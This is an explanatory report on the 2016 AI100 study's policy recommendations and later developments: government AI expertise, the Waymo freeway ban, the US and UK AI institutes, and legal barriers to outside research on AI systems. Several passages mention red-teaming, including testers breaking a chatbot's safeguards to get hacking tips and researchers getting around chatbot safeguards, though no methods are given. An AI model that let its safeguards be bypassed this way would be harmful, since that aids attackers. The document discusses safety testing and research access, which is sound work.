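# The 2016 AI100 report's policy recommendations on government expertise, research and regulation

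## What the 2016 panel was asked and what it recommended

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) is the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel of experts about every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. Most of the report surveys how AI might change a typical North American city. In the last chapter, on public policy, the panel asked governments to acquire technical expertise in AI and to remove obstacles to outside research on AI systems. It also asked public and private funders to pay for more study of AI's social effects, and advised against regulating AI as if it were a single thing.

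### Where AI100 came from

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its three subgroups studied short-term problems, long-term worries such as loss of control, and ethical and legal questions. The members met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described the group as enthusiastic about AI's benefits and sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers would design ever more intelligent computers. They described the field as making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

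Horvitz concluded that one study could not deal with so many questions. In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that set out the new project, Horvitz (2014) proposed a hundred-year programme, with a university as the most stable host. Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014, and the project began that December. Under the memo's plan, a Standing Committee with rotating membership directs AI100. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, which works for about a year and then publishes its assessment and recommendations.

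The Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz chaired the first committee, which had seven members, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study*. The membership list of the 2008–2009 panel, which AAAI still publishes, includes four of those seven and five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2016 report.

### A narrow charge and a short schedule

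The Standing Committee had expected to spend several years choosing a topic and finding people. Within months, its members decided that AI was entering daily life too quickly for them to wait that long, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). The committee wrote the panel's charge in the summer of 2015, and the Study Panel, chaired by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, started work that autumn. Panel members brainstormed online, drafted several sections in a single day at a conference in February 2016, settled the main messages at another conference in July, and published the report on 1 September.

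The committee asked the panel to identify likely advances in AI over fifteen years and their effects on daily life in cities, and to say what scientific, engineering, legal and policy work would steer those effects towards the good of society. It had considered other themes, including a survey of AI's subfields and a close study of one technology. It chose cities because many kinds of AI come together there in people's lives, and North American cities because the panel lacked the time to cover the variety of cities elsewhere properly. This focus excluded military uses. The panel picked eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment.

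The seventeen members were AI researchers from universities and companies, and scholars of law, political science, policy and economics. In the preface to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence report, the Standing Committee called them diverse in specialty and region. Two years later, Grosz and Stone conceded that haste had left the panel less varied in field and geography than they wanted, and that several readers had pointed this out. Only two members worked outside the United States and Canada, one at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and one at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The committee has since added more members from the social sciences and humanities.

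The panel called its recommendations "broadly applicable to other places over time", but nearly all the laws and agencies it discussed are American. The main foreign evidence in the policy chapter is a study that compared privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries.

### The three recommendations

The panel numbered its recommendations and gave a short reason for each. In the order of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence report, they are:

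1. The panel asked governments to "define a path toward accruing technical expertise in AI", from the local level to the national. Cities, states and national agencies should have people who can judge an AI system for themselves, without relying on the firm that sells it.
2. It asked them to "remove the perceived and actual impediments" facing people who study whether AI systems are fair and secure, how they treat privacy and what they do to society. Academics, journalists and other outsiders should be able to take a company's system apart and test it without worrying that an ambiguous law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or the anti-circumvention rule of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids the work.
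3. It called for more money, from governments and private funders alike, for "interdisciplinary studies of the societal impacts of AI". That means paying for teams that join computer science with fields such as law and economics, work on which the panel thought society was spending too little.

At the start of the chapter, the panel said that policy should encourage helpful innovation, spread expertise, and get companies and citizens to take responsibility for the problems AI raises, rather than aim for "more" or "stricter" regulation. But it also accepted that AI will require "new or retooled laws and policies". It expected various industries to need their own rules, and it wanted officials who could write them.

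The panel presented the three recommendations separately, but each is much less useful without the other two, as one of the panel's own examples shows. Some states use software to predict which prisoners will reoffend, and consider the prediction when deciding on parole. Race can affect the prediction even when nobody enters it as data, because a zip code may correlate with race. Someone independent of the vendor has to probe the software to find out whether this happens, and the second recommendation would make that legally safe. The work needs a statistician and probably someone who knows how parole boards decide, and the third recommendation would pay them. Their findings then have to reach an official who can follow the statistics and has the standing to change or drop the software, a need the first recommendation addresses. Even a well-trained official has mostly the vendor's figures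 to go on without outside research, and if there is no such official, the research may go unread while the state continues, in the panel's phrase, to "simply take the word of industry technologists".

### Two premises about the technology

The 2016 advice from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel rested partly on its belief that AI would advance "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which the panel thought would make it easier for society to adapt. The first recommendation depends on this belief more than the panel acknowledged. A "path toward accruing" expertise takes years of hiring and training, so it works only if AI advances slowly enough for governments to do this.

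The panel hedged by adding that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data "can occasionally lead to novel, game-changing applications". *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), a set of slides from December 2016, lists a similar warning among the findings of the 2008–2009 panel, which advised being ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning. However, none of the three recommendations covers what a government should do if such a jump comes. The panel came closest near the end of the chapter, where it remarked that policies would need continual re-evaluation against evidence from systems in use.

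The other premise was that AI systems were specialised tools. The panel saw no "general purpose" AI in any of the approaches it considered, and wrote that each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". When the report was published, Stone forecast in Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* that "specialized AI applications" would become more common and more useful. In 2018 Grosz and Stone still described a general-purpose AI that could go into any device as science fiction. They wrote that people tend to assume AI that can help drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, although the two tasks need very different algorithms.

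This premise matters most for regulation. If engineers build every system for one job, the agency that already oversees that job can also oversee the system. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can oversee a diagnostic device, and the Federal Aviation Administration can oversee a drone. The case for research access and funding depends much less on the premise, because outsiders would also have reason to test a general-purpose system.

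### Early reception

Grosz and Stone, the two chairs, list coverage of the report by the New York Times, the Christian Science Monitor, NPR, the BBC and CBC radio, requests to translate it into several languages, and its use in university AI classes. They also mention that Finland's prime minister, Juha Sipilä, invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. Apart from a claim about the White House, the chairs' own list shows interest in the report more than changes in policy.

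John Markoff's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New York Times on the same day as the report, described talks among large technology companies about a body to police their own AI work. Markoff wrote that one of the industry's main concerns was that regulators would impose rules. He also noted that Horvitz had funded the Stanford project and was one of the executives in the industry talks. Stone told Markoff that the panel did not oppose all regulation: "We're saying that there is a right way and a wrong way."

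Horvitz's double role does not show that industry shaped the panel's advice, since he held only one of the seven seats on the Standing Committee and was not on the panel, most of whose members were academics. Still, the panel's warning against "stricter" regulation was welcome advice for technology companies, and one panel member worked for Microsoft and another for X, Google's research laboratory.

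### The White House report of October 2016

Six weeks later, the US government published its own advice in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dated 12 October. The report made 23 recommendations and came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch.

The two documents give nearly the same advice on expertise. The Council held that agencies need their own technical experts to regulate AI well, including at senior level and at every stage of rule-making. It gave more practical advice than the AI100 panel on how to get them, pointing to an existing programme that lends staff between federal agencies and universities, states and other bodies. It also showed that agencies were unevenly equipped. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year for research and development, while the Department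 of Labor had $14 million. But the Council's hiring advice was for federal agencies, whereas the panel had asked for expertise at all levels of government.

The panel's second recommendation has no counterpart among the National Science and Technology Council's 23, none of which deals with the CFAA, the DMCA or any other legal barrier to outside research. The council described the kind of testing that outsiders would do, such as "black-box testing", in which a tester feeds a system made-up inputs and observes the outputs, but it recommended that government do the checking. It said that federal agencies that use AI for important decisions about individuals should verify that the systems work and are fair, and that agencies that give grants to states and cities for such systems should ask for evidence of the same.

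The Council wanted more spending, but mainly on a different kind of research. It put federal spending on unclassified AI research and development at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and urged a steady increase, with an emphasis on basic and long-term work, which private firms neglect because they cannot capture the returns. A footnote mentions the need for researchers outside the technical disciplines to study AI's effects on the economy, health and society. The administration may have been more interested in such studies than the footnote suggests, since a separate strategic plan for federal AI research came out alongside the report.

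The Council and the panel held similar views on regulation. The Council wrote that when a product containing AI falls under existing rules, officials should first ask whether those rules already cover the risk, and adapt them if they do not. It used cars and drones as examples. It also shared the panel's view of the technology, distinguishing "Narrow AI", which handles particular tasks, from "General AI", which it considered at least decades away. Unlike the panel, it recommended that the government watch for milestones that might show this view to be wrong and report on them regularly to senior officials. It also covered autonomous weapons, which the panel's charge had excluded.

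Grosz and Stone write that their AI100 report helped shape both the White House workshops on AI and the reports that followed. The published report came too late to shape the workshops. The White House held five of them, the first in Seattle on 24 May 2016 and the last in New York on 7 July, and AI100 published eight weeks after the last one. The panel's members or drafts may have had some influence earlier, since the panel had draft text from February and Stanford co-hosted the workshop in Palo Alto, but Grosz and Stone give no details.

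AI100 may have influenced the National Science and Technology Council's October report. The report cites AI100 in three footnotes, once for its history of the field and twice as an example of an effort to forecast AI, but never for its policy advice. On regulation, the Council could also draw on comments it had requested from the public. It received 161 responses by 22 July and reported a general consensus among them that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

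## Technical expertise inside government

The 2016 panel argues for technical expertise in government because officials who do not understand a system can make two opposite mistakes. The argument takes up one short passage in AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, the online edition of the policy chapter.

### Two errors with one cause

Officials who decide whether a hospital, school or police force may use an AI system need some idea of how safe it is and how well it works. If they cannot judge this themselves, they may refuse a promising application. Or they may trust the company selling the system, which knows the most about it but also has the most to gain from approval, and allow a system that nobody has vetted properly.

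This is why the panel asked for expertise rather than for "more" or "less" regulation. A stricter office approves fewer bad systems but also rejects more good ones, and a laxer office does the reverse. Only an office that is better at telling good systems from bad can reduce both errors. However, the panel gave no real example of either error and did not discuss officials' incentives. The public notices when an approved system injures someone but seldom hears of the injuries a rejected system would have prevented, so even a well-informed official has a reason to reject too many systems.

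As well as engineers, the panel asked for people who can analyse how AI technologies interact with "programmatic objectives, and overall societal values", meaning what a public programme is for and what society cares about. The chapter mentions that some speech recognition works poorly for women and for people with accents. Suppose a city wants to use such software to answer its benefits helpline. An engineer can measure the error rate for each group of callers, and a benefits manager knows which callers will lose money if the software misunderstands them. Someone then has to decide whether shorter waits for most people justify worse service for a few. If three separate offices handle these questions, the engineer may report only an average error rate, and the other two may never learn about the trade-off.

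The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel addressed its report to local, national and international governments, and named local officials among those who might make either error. It did not explain why local expertise matters, but one reason may be that cities and states in the United States run most of the schools, police forces and roads the report discusses, so many decisions about AI fall to them.

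### California and Waymo's freeway permit

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to make a decision of this kind about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Separately, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

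The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo responded that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It then also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was its second freeway halt of the year.

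Waymo's own analysis, however, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. An official who wants to use that figure has to know several things about it.

An official assessing the safety of Waymo's cars on freeways would need to know how many of their miles were driven there. In an invented example, freeways make up 5% of the miles, human drivers crash equally often per mile on all roads, and Waymo's cars crash twice as often as humans on freeways. Waymo could still report 82% fewer injury crashes than humans overall if it had about 92% fewer on other streets. An excellent average is therefore compatible with a poor record on freeways. In reality, human drivers crash less often per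 mile on freeways than on city streets, so the official would also need a human benchmark for freeways alone.

Waymo's count of injury crashes also misses dangerous driving that injures nobody, such as entering a closed work zone, although the next car to do so may hit a road worker at high speed. Deaths are too rare to make up for this omission. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

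The official should also ask which human drivers Waymo compared its cars with, and whether the figure reflects the cars' current software or an average over several years of versions. A crash rate also does not measure the risk created by shared software. A flaw in that software can make many cars repeat the same mistake, as three did on Route 101, whereas one driver's inattention seldom makes another driver inattentive.

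The DMV may still have been wrong. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban pushes passengers into more dangerous cars. The panel foresaw the pressure on officials when it wrote that self-driving cars might have fewer accidents than human drivers but that those accidents would "attract more attention". Still, the DMV restricted only freeway driving and left Waymo on city streets, where most of the favourable evidence probably comes from. This was more careful than banning the cars completely or trusting the company's average.

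### A shared pool of experts

California has a large state government and years of experience with driverless cars, but most of the about 90,000 local governments in the United States will never employ an AI specialist. One answer is to pool experts in a central body, as *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who later sat on the 2016 panel, wrote the paper for the Brookings Institution.

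Calo's commission would mainly advise. It would employ engineers and other specialists, fund research, and help federal agencies, states and courts with questions about robots that they could not answer alone. Calo noted that the road safety agency had to borrow engineers from NASA to investigate sudden acceleration in Toyota cars.

The AI100 chapter cites the proposal in a footnote to its discussion of software components, though the panel did not endorse the commission. Developers assemble modern software from parts that several vendors supply for many uses. The panel thought it unworkable to hold every supplier to the standards of the most dangerous use, and unwise to let unregulated parts into safety-critical systems. Regulators therefore have to judge which parts matter in which systems, and the panel concluded that they would need greater expertise "at a minimum".

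The main objection to a central body is that its staff may know AI well but understand individual sectors poorly. A computer vision specialist may not know how road crews mark a closure or how the highway patrol slows traffic, and the Waymo case depended on both. Calo's proposed commission, which Congress never created, partly meets this objection because it would only advise the agency in charge, which would still make the decision. A central pool would reduce the number of experts government needs, but each agency would still need at least a few who can ask the commission the right questions and understand its answers.

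### Hiring drives and staff cuts in the United States

The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, required the Office of Personnel Management to identify the skills that AI jobs need, estimate how many federal employees hold those jobs, and forecast how many AI workers agencies would need. The AI Training Act of October 2022 added a training programme for staff who buy technology. In October 2023 President Biden ordered an "AI talent surge", and the White House reported in July 2024 that agencies had hired more than 200 people. The federal government has over two million civilian employees. None of the three measures put experts into city or state governments.

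President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and large staff cuts followed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets technical standards, has lost more than 700 positions since then, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory shrank by nearly a quarter in a year, losing about 89 people and leaving 289. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 3,400 staff at the end of the Biden administration and has since lost more than 1,000 of them, CyberScoop reported. These totals cover all kinds of staff, so we cannot tell from them how many AI specialists left.

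Governments lose expertise much faster than they gain it. At a House appropriations hearing, Republican congressman Mark Amodei told the White House budget director that nobody can "flip a light switch on" and have 600 new people at the cybersecurity agency. The panel recommended a gradual "path toward accruing" expertise, which also depends on each government keeping the people its predecessors hired.

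### The American and British AI institutes

The closest American equivalent to a shared pool of AI experts is a small institute inside NIST. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes how the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the latest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence".

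According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's official mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, an awkward task for a body that is supposed to test those companies' products impartially. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says that leading companies voluntarily let the institute evaluate their most capable models before release.

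Britain founded its own institute in November 2023. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, besides those in policy and operations. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and calls the American body "tiny".

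The British institute's staff do difficult technical work. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers describe breaking through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and then obtaining hacking tips. They have found major gaps in every leading model they tested, and they pass their results to the companies, which try to fix the problems. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of cyberattacks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, and it published findings within six days of the announcement.

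However, AISI has no more power over companies than CAISI does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. Accounts differ on how much the companies show it. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training data and techniques.

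### NIST and the lattice results

In late 2026 NIST had to assess an AI-related finding in cryptography, a field it has worked in for decades. Its predecessor issued a national encryption standard in 1977, and in 2016 NIST opened an international competition for post-quantum cryptography, meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two of the resulting standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

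On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results from one of its AI models, including a new quantum algorithm for attacking some of these problems. The algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains why it would be a mistake for an official to withdraw the standards on the basis of that running time alone. At the key sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. It would be faster only on much larger problems.

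Three days later NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, and called for existing projections to be re-examined because AI is quickly improving analytical tools. The outside group also advised continuing the move, since the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. But it expected the attack to improve and wanted NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics.

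NIST avoided both errors the panel described. It didn't abandon a sound standard in alarm, and it didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the results meant. But the case was favourable because Anthropic had published the mathematics, so anyone with the training could check it, whereas testing an AI model requires access to the model.

NIST's judgment was sound, but it also lacked the staff to carry out its own advice. NIST validates the encryption in products that the government buys, and its last 30 validations before early 2026 took an average of 348 days. The validation programme had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. According to CyberScoop, the programme's manager, David Hawes, told an advisory board that this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter without those losses.

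### Pay, turnover and access

Governments cannot match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions to work there, according to The New York Times. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the American institute should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported. Short tours bring in people with recent knowledge of the technology, but they cause constant turnover, and staff who expect to return to industry may hesitate to offend a future employer. Ian Hogarth, now AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic when he joined, but selling past investments does not remove conflicts over future jobs.

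More money would help. A bill before Congress would give the American institute $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. But all six of the institute's teams were closed to new applicants when NIST updated its careers page on 30 September 2026.

Its leadership has been unstable too. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director in April 2026, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned after three months and NIST's director took over as acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally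 to a White House office. Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear this could lead the institute to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope it will bring prominence and money.

Hiring experts does not give them a right to see the systems they must judge. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that the British government proposed powers in October 2026 to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of legal powers over model access as a gap in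 British policy.

Even agencies with deep expertise can depend on what companies choose to tell them. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these weaknesses to the US government. The companies had the models that made the discoveries, so the government's warning of 2 December drew on their disclosures.

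Secrecy can also keep expertise from the officials who need it. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The office also noted that a June executive order had assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities. The institute has not stopped publishing entirely. NIST has since released draft guidance on evaluation, which is open for comment until February 2027. Secrecy may be justified when a test result would help attackers, but a city that cannot afford its own testers can use only the results that federal experts publish.

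## Research on AI's effects: legal barriers and funding

Government experts can examine only a small share of the AI systems in use, so much of the checking falls to academics, journalists and other outsiders. The 2016 panel thought two unclear laws and a lack of money were hindering them.

### How the two laws could apply to a hiring test

Suppose an academic wants to test whether a job site's algorithm ranks women below equally qualified men. The academic opens accounts for invented job seekers who differ only in sex and compares how they rank. The site's terms of service forbid false information, so every test account breaks them.

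The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and it covers practically any server on the internet. On a broad reading, a site gives permission only to users who obey its terms. An academic who broke those terms by inventing a profile would lose that permission, and looking at the site's rankings afterwards would be a federal offence. The Act also allows some civil suits, so the company might sue even if prosecutors didn't bring charges.

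The DMCA rule matters if the academic wants to see why the algorithm ranks people as it does. The rule, Section 1201 of US copyright law, forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can be a computer program. An academic who decrypts the vendor's program to read its ranking code may break the rule even without distributing a copy.

The panel referred to "perceived and actual" impediments in AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* because it was unclear how far these laws reach. A university lawyer who knows of the broad reading may advise against a study, and a doctoral student who can't afford a legal defence may choose a safer subject. Even if the study is lawful, no court can confirm this if nobody does it, so the next researcher faces the same doubt. A clear statement from a court or a prosecutor may be enough to remove a perceived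 impediment, but removing an actual one requires a change in the law.

### Two court rulings on the CFAA

In June 2016, shortly before the panel published its report, four academics and a journalism organisation challenged the CFAA in court. Two plaintiffs and one free-speech claim remained when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The remaining plaintiffs, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned nearly the same study as the academic above. They would post invented jobs and invented job seekers on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, and check whether race, gender or age affected the rankings. Each posting would state that it was not real, to avoid misleading other users.

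The government argued that the two men faced no credible threat of prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that although he did not expect a prosecution on similar facts, one was not "impossible". Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to criminal charges. The judge found the threat credible enough for the case to go ahead, and then held that the planned research was not a crime. "Perceived" and "actual" impediments are therefore harder to separate than the panel's phrase suggests, because nobody could be sure which kind the researchers faced until the judge ruled.

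Under the ruling, people access a computer without authorisation only if they get past an "authentication gate", such as a password check, that is meant to keep them out. A researcher who logs in to a test account with its own password does not do this. The judge thought terms of service were a poor basis for criminal law because they are long, change often and go largely unread, and because making a breach of them criminal would let each website owner decide what counts as a crime.

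The judge did not rule on the free-speech claim or on whether a letter ordering a researcher to stop would withdraw permission. The judge also noted that a breach of terms might still have consequences under civil law. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) added that the ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

The Supreme Court took up the same statute a year later, in a case about a police officer who had searched a police database for an improper purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held 6–3 that someone who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for another. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot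 enter a given part of a system.

This reading applies nationwide, in both civil suits and prosecutions, because both rest on the same words in the statute. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not explain how someone must get around a gate to break the law. The Court also did not decide whether a gate has to be technical. If a contract can count as a gate, a site might still shut researchers out with a sentence in its terms.

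### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced for the first time that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. The full policy is in *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for prosecutors that was still in place in May 2026. The section lists "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" among the breaches of contract that do not by themselves end a user's authorisation.

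This passage about contracts protects the academic. The better-known promise to researchers may not help, because the policy defines their work as dealing with a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a tool that ranks women lower may have no weakness that an attacker could use.

The department also took a position on the cease-and-desist letters that the judge in *Sandvig* had left aside. Once a user has received and understood a clear written demand to stop, prosecutors will treat any further access as unauthorised. A company that dislikes a study can therefore put the academic at legal risk by sending a letter.

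The policy binds only federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no right they could enforce in court, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. It also does not affect civil suits under the CFAA, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes.

### The 2024 copyright rulemaking

Every three years the Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201 and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides whether to grant them. Security researchers already had an exemption, but it was unclear whether it covered tests for bias. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics wanted the exemption to cover research on AI's trustworthiness in general.

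NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult in these proceedings, supported the request, and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the research's value. Trade groups for app developers, creative industries and the companies behind copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed it. They objected that the exemption was far too broad and might even cover disc players with AI features. They also argued that contracts, rather than technical locks, hindered the researchers.

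The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, agreed with them about contracts. In the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she examined the obstacles researchers had described and found that opening a new account after a ban does not bypass a lock, although hacking the login system could. She also found that researchers who space out their queries to stay under a usage limit are complying with it. On the evidence she had, researchers who got around a chatbot's safeguards did not appear to circumvent anything that section 1201 protects. She considered the research important and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption because companies could close researchers' accounts with or without it. The Librarian of Congress adopted her advice in full, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

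The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the refusal "good news" because it implies that common research techniques are lawful under section 1201. That reasoning can partly substitute for an exemption in removing a perceived impediment, but it gives researchers weaker protection. A court need not follow it, and the Register repeatedly described the evidence as thin. She also analysed only generative systems that companies run on their own servers, which excludes, for example, a hiring program that sorts applicants on an employer's computer. The academics had argued that most AI systems are not generative, but gave no specific case in which section 1201 had stopped research on a non-generative system.

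The two sides also disagreed about what counts as proof. In a letter to the office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence that unclear law was discouraging research. The Register wanted evidence that section 1201 itself was the cause. Her doubt was reasonable, since the signatures showed that people were worried, not that they had abandoned projects. But her standard is hard to meet when a law deters researchers from starting studies, because there is little record of studies that never began.

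In late 2026 the academic with test accounts faces much less legal risk than in 2016. Federal prosecutors are very unlikely to charge the academic merely for breaking a public job site's terms. The company can still sue for breach of contract, and the risk rises sharply if the academic carries on after a written order to stop. Decrypting the hiring tool remains legally doubtful unless the work fits the exemption for security research. The two rulings and the two agencies' decisions do not give the academic a right to an account.

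### Accounts and access at a company's discretion

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies as they stood in early 2024. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) The terms of most popular services banned much of the work that safety research requires, such as trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech to test its safeguards. Researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of the paper's authors, the artist Reid Southen, had tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended the account without giving a reason. The paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

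A ban can disrupt more than the study that prompted it, because researchers often use the same account for other work. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers ran only milder tests or shared their findings only with close contacts. Most testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and run without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Outside scrutiny therefore depended partly on how easy a model was to test, whether or not it was among the riskiest.

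This account of researchers' behaviour comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who were also campaigning for change and so may have overstated the problem. The account may also understate it because, as the authors acknowledge, they heard from people who did safety research and not from those who had given it up.

Some companies ran programmes that gave selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Applicants often heard nothing back, and many believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI. These programmes produce useful research, but a company that chooses who studies its systems can exclude its critics without explaining why.

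### Safe harbors and reporting rules

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue people who follow its published rules for finding and reporting flaws. The company would treat their access as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Both laws depend on whether the owner has given permission, so a company can remove much of the civil risk without waiting for Congress. It cannot protect researchers from criminal charges, for instance over images that are illegal to generate.

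The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. A university or another trusted body would approve researchers in advance, or the company would offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

Some companies already had legal safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered ordinary security bugs. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so their promises not to sue good-faith researchers offered little protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper.

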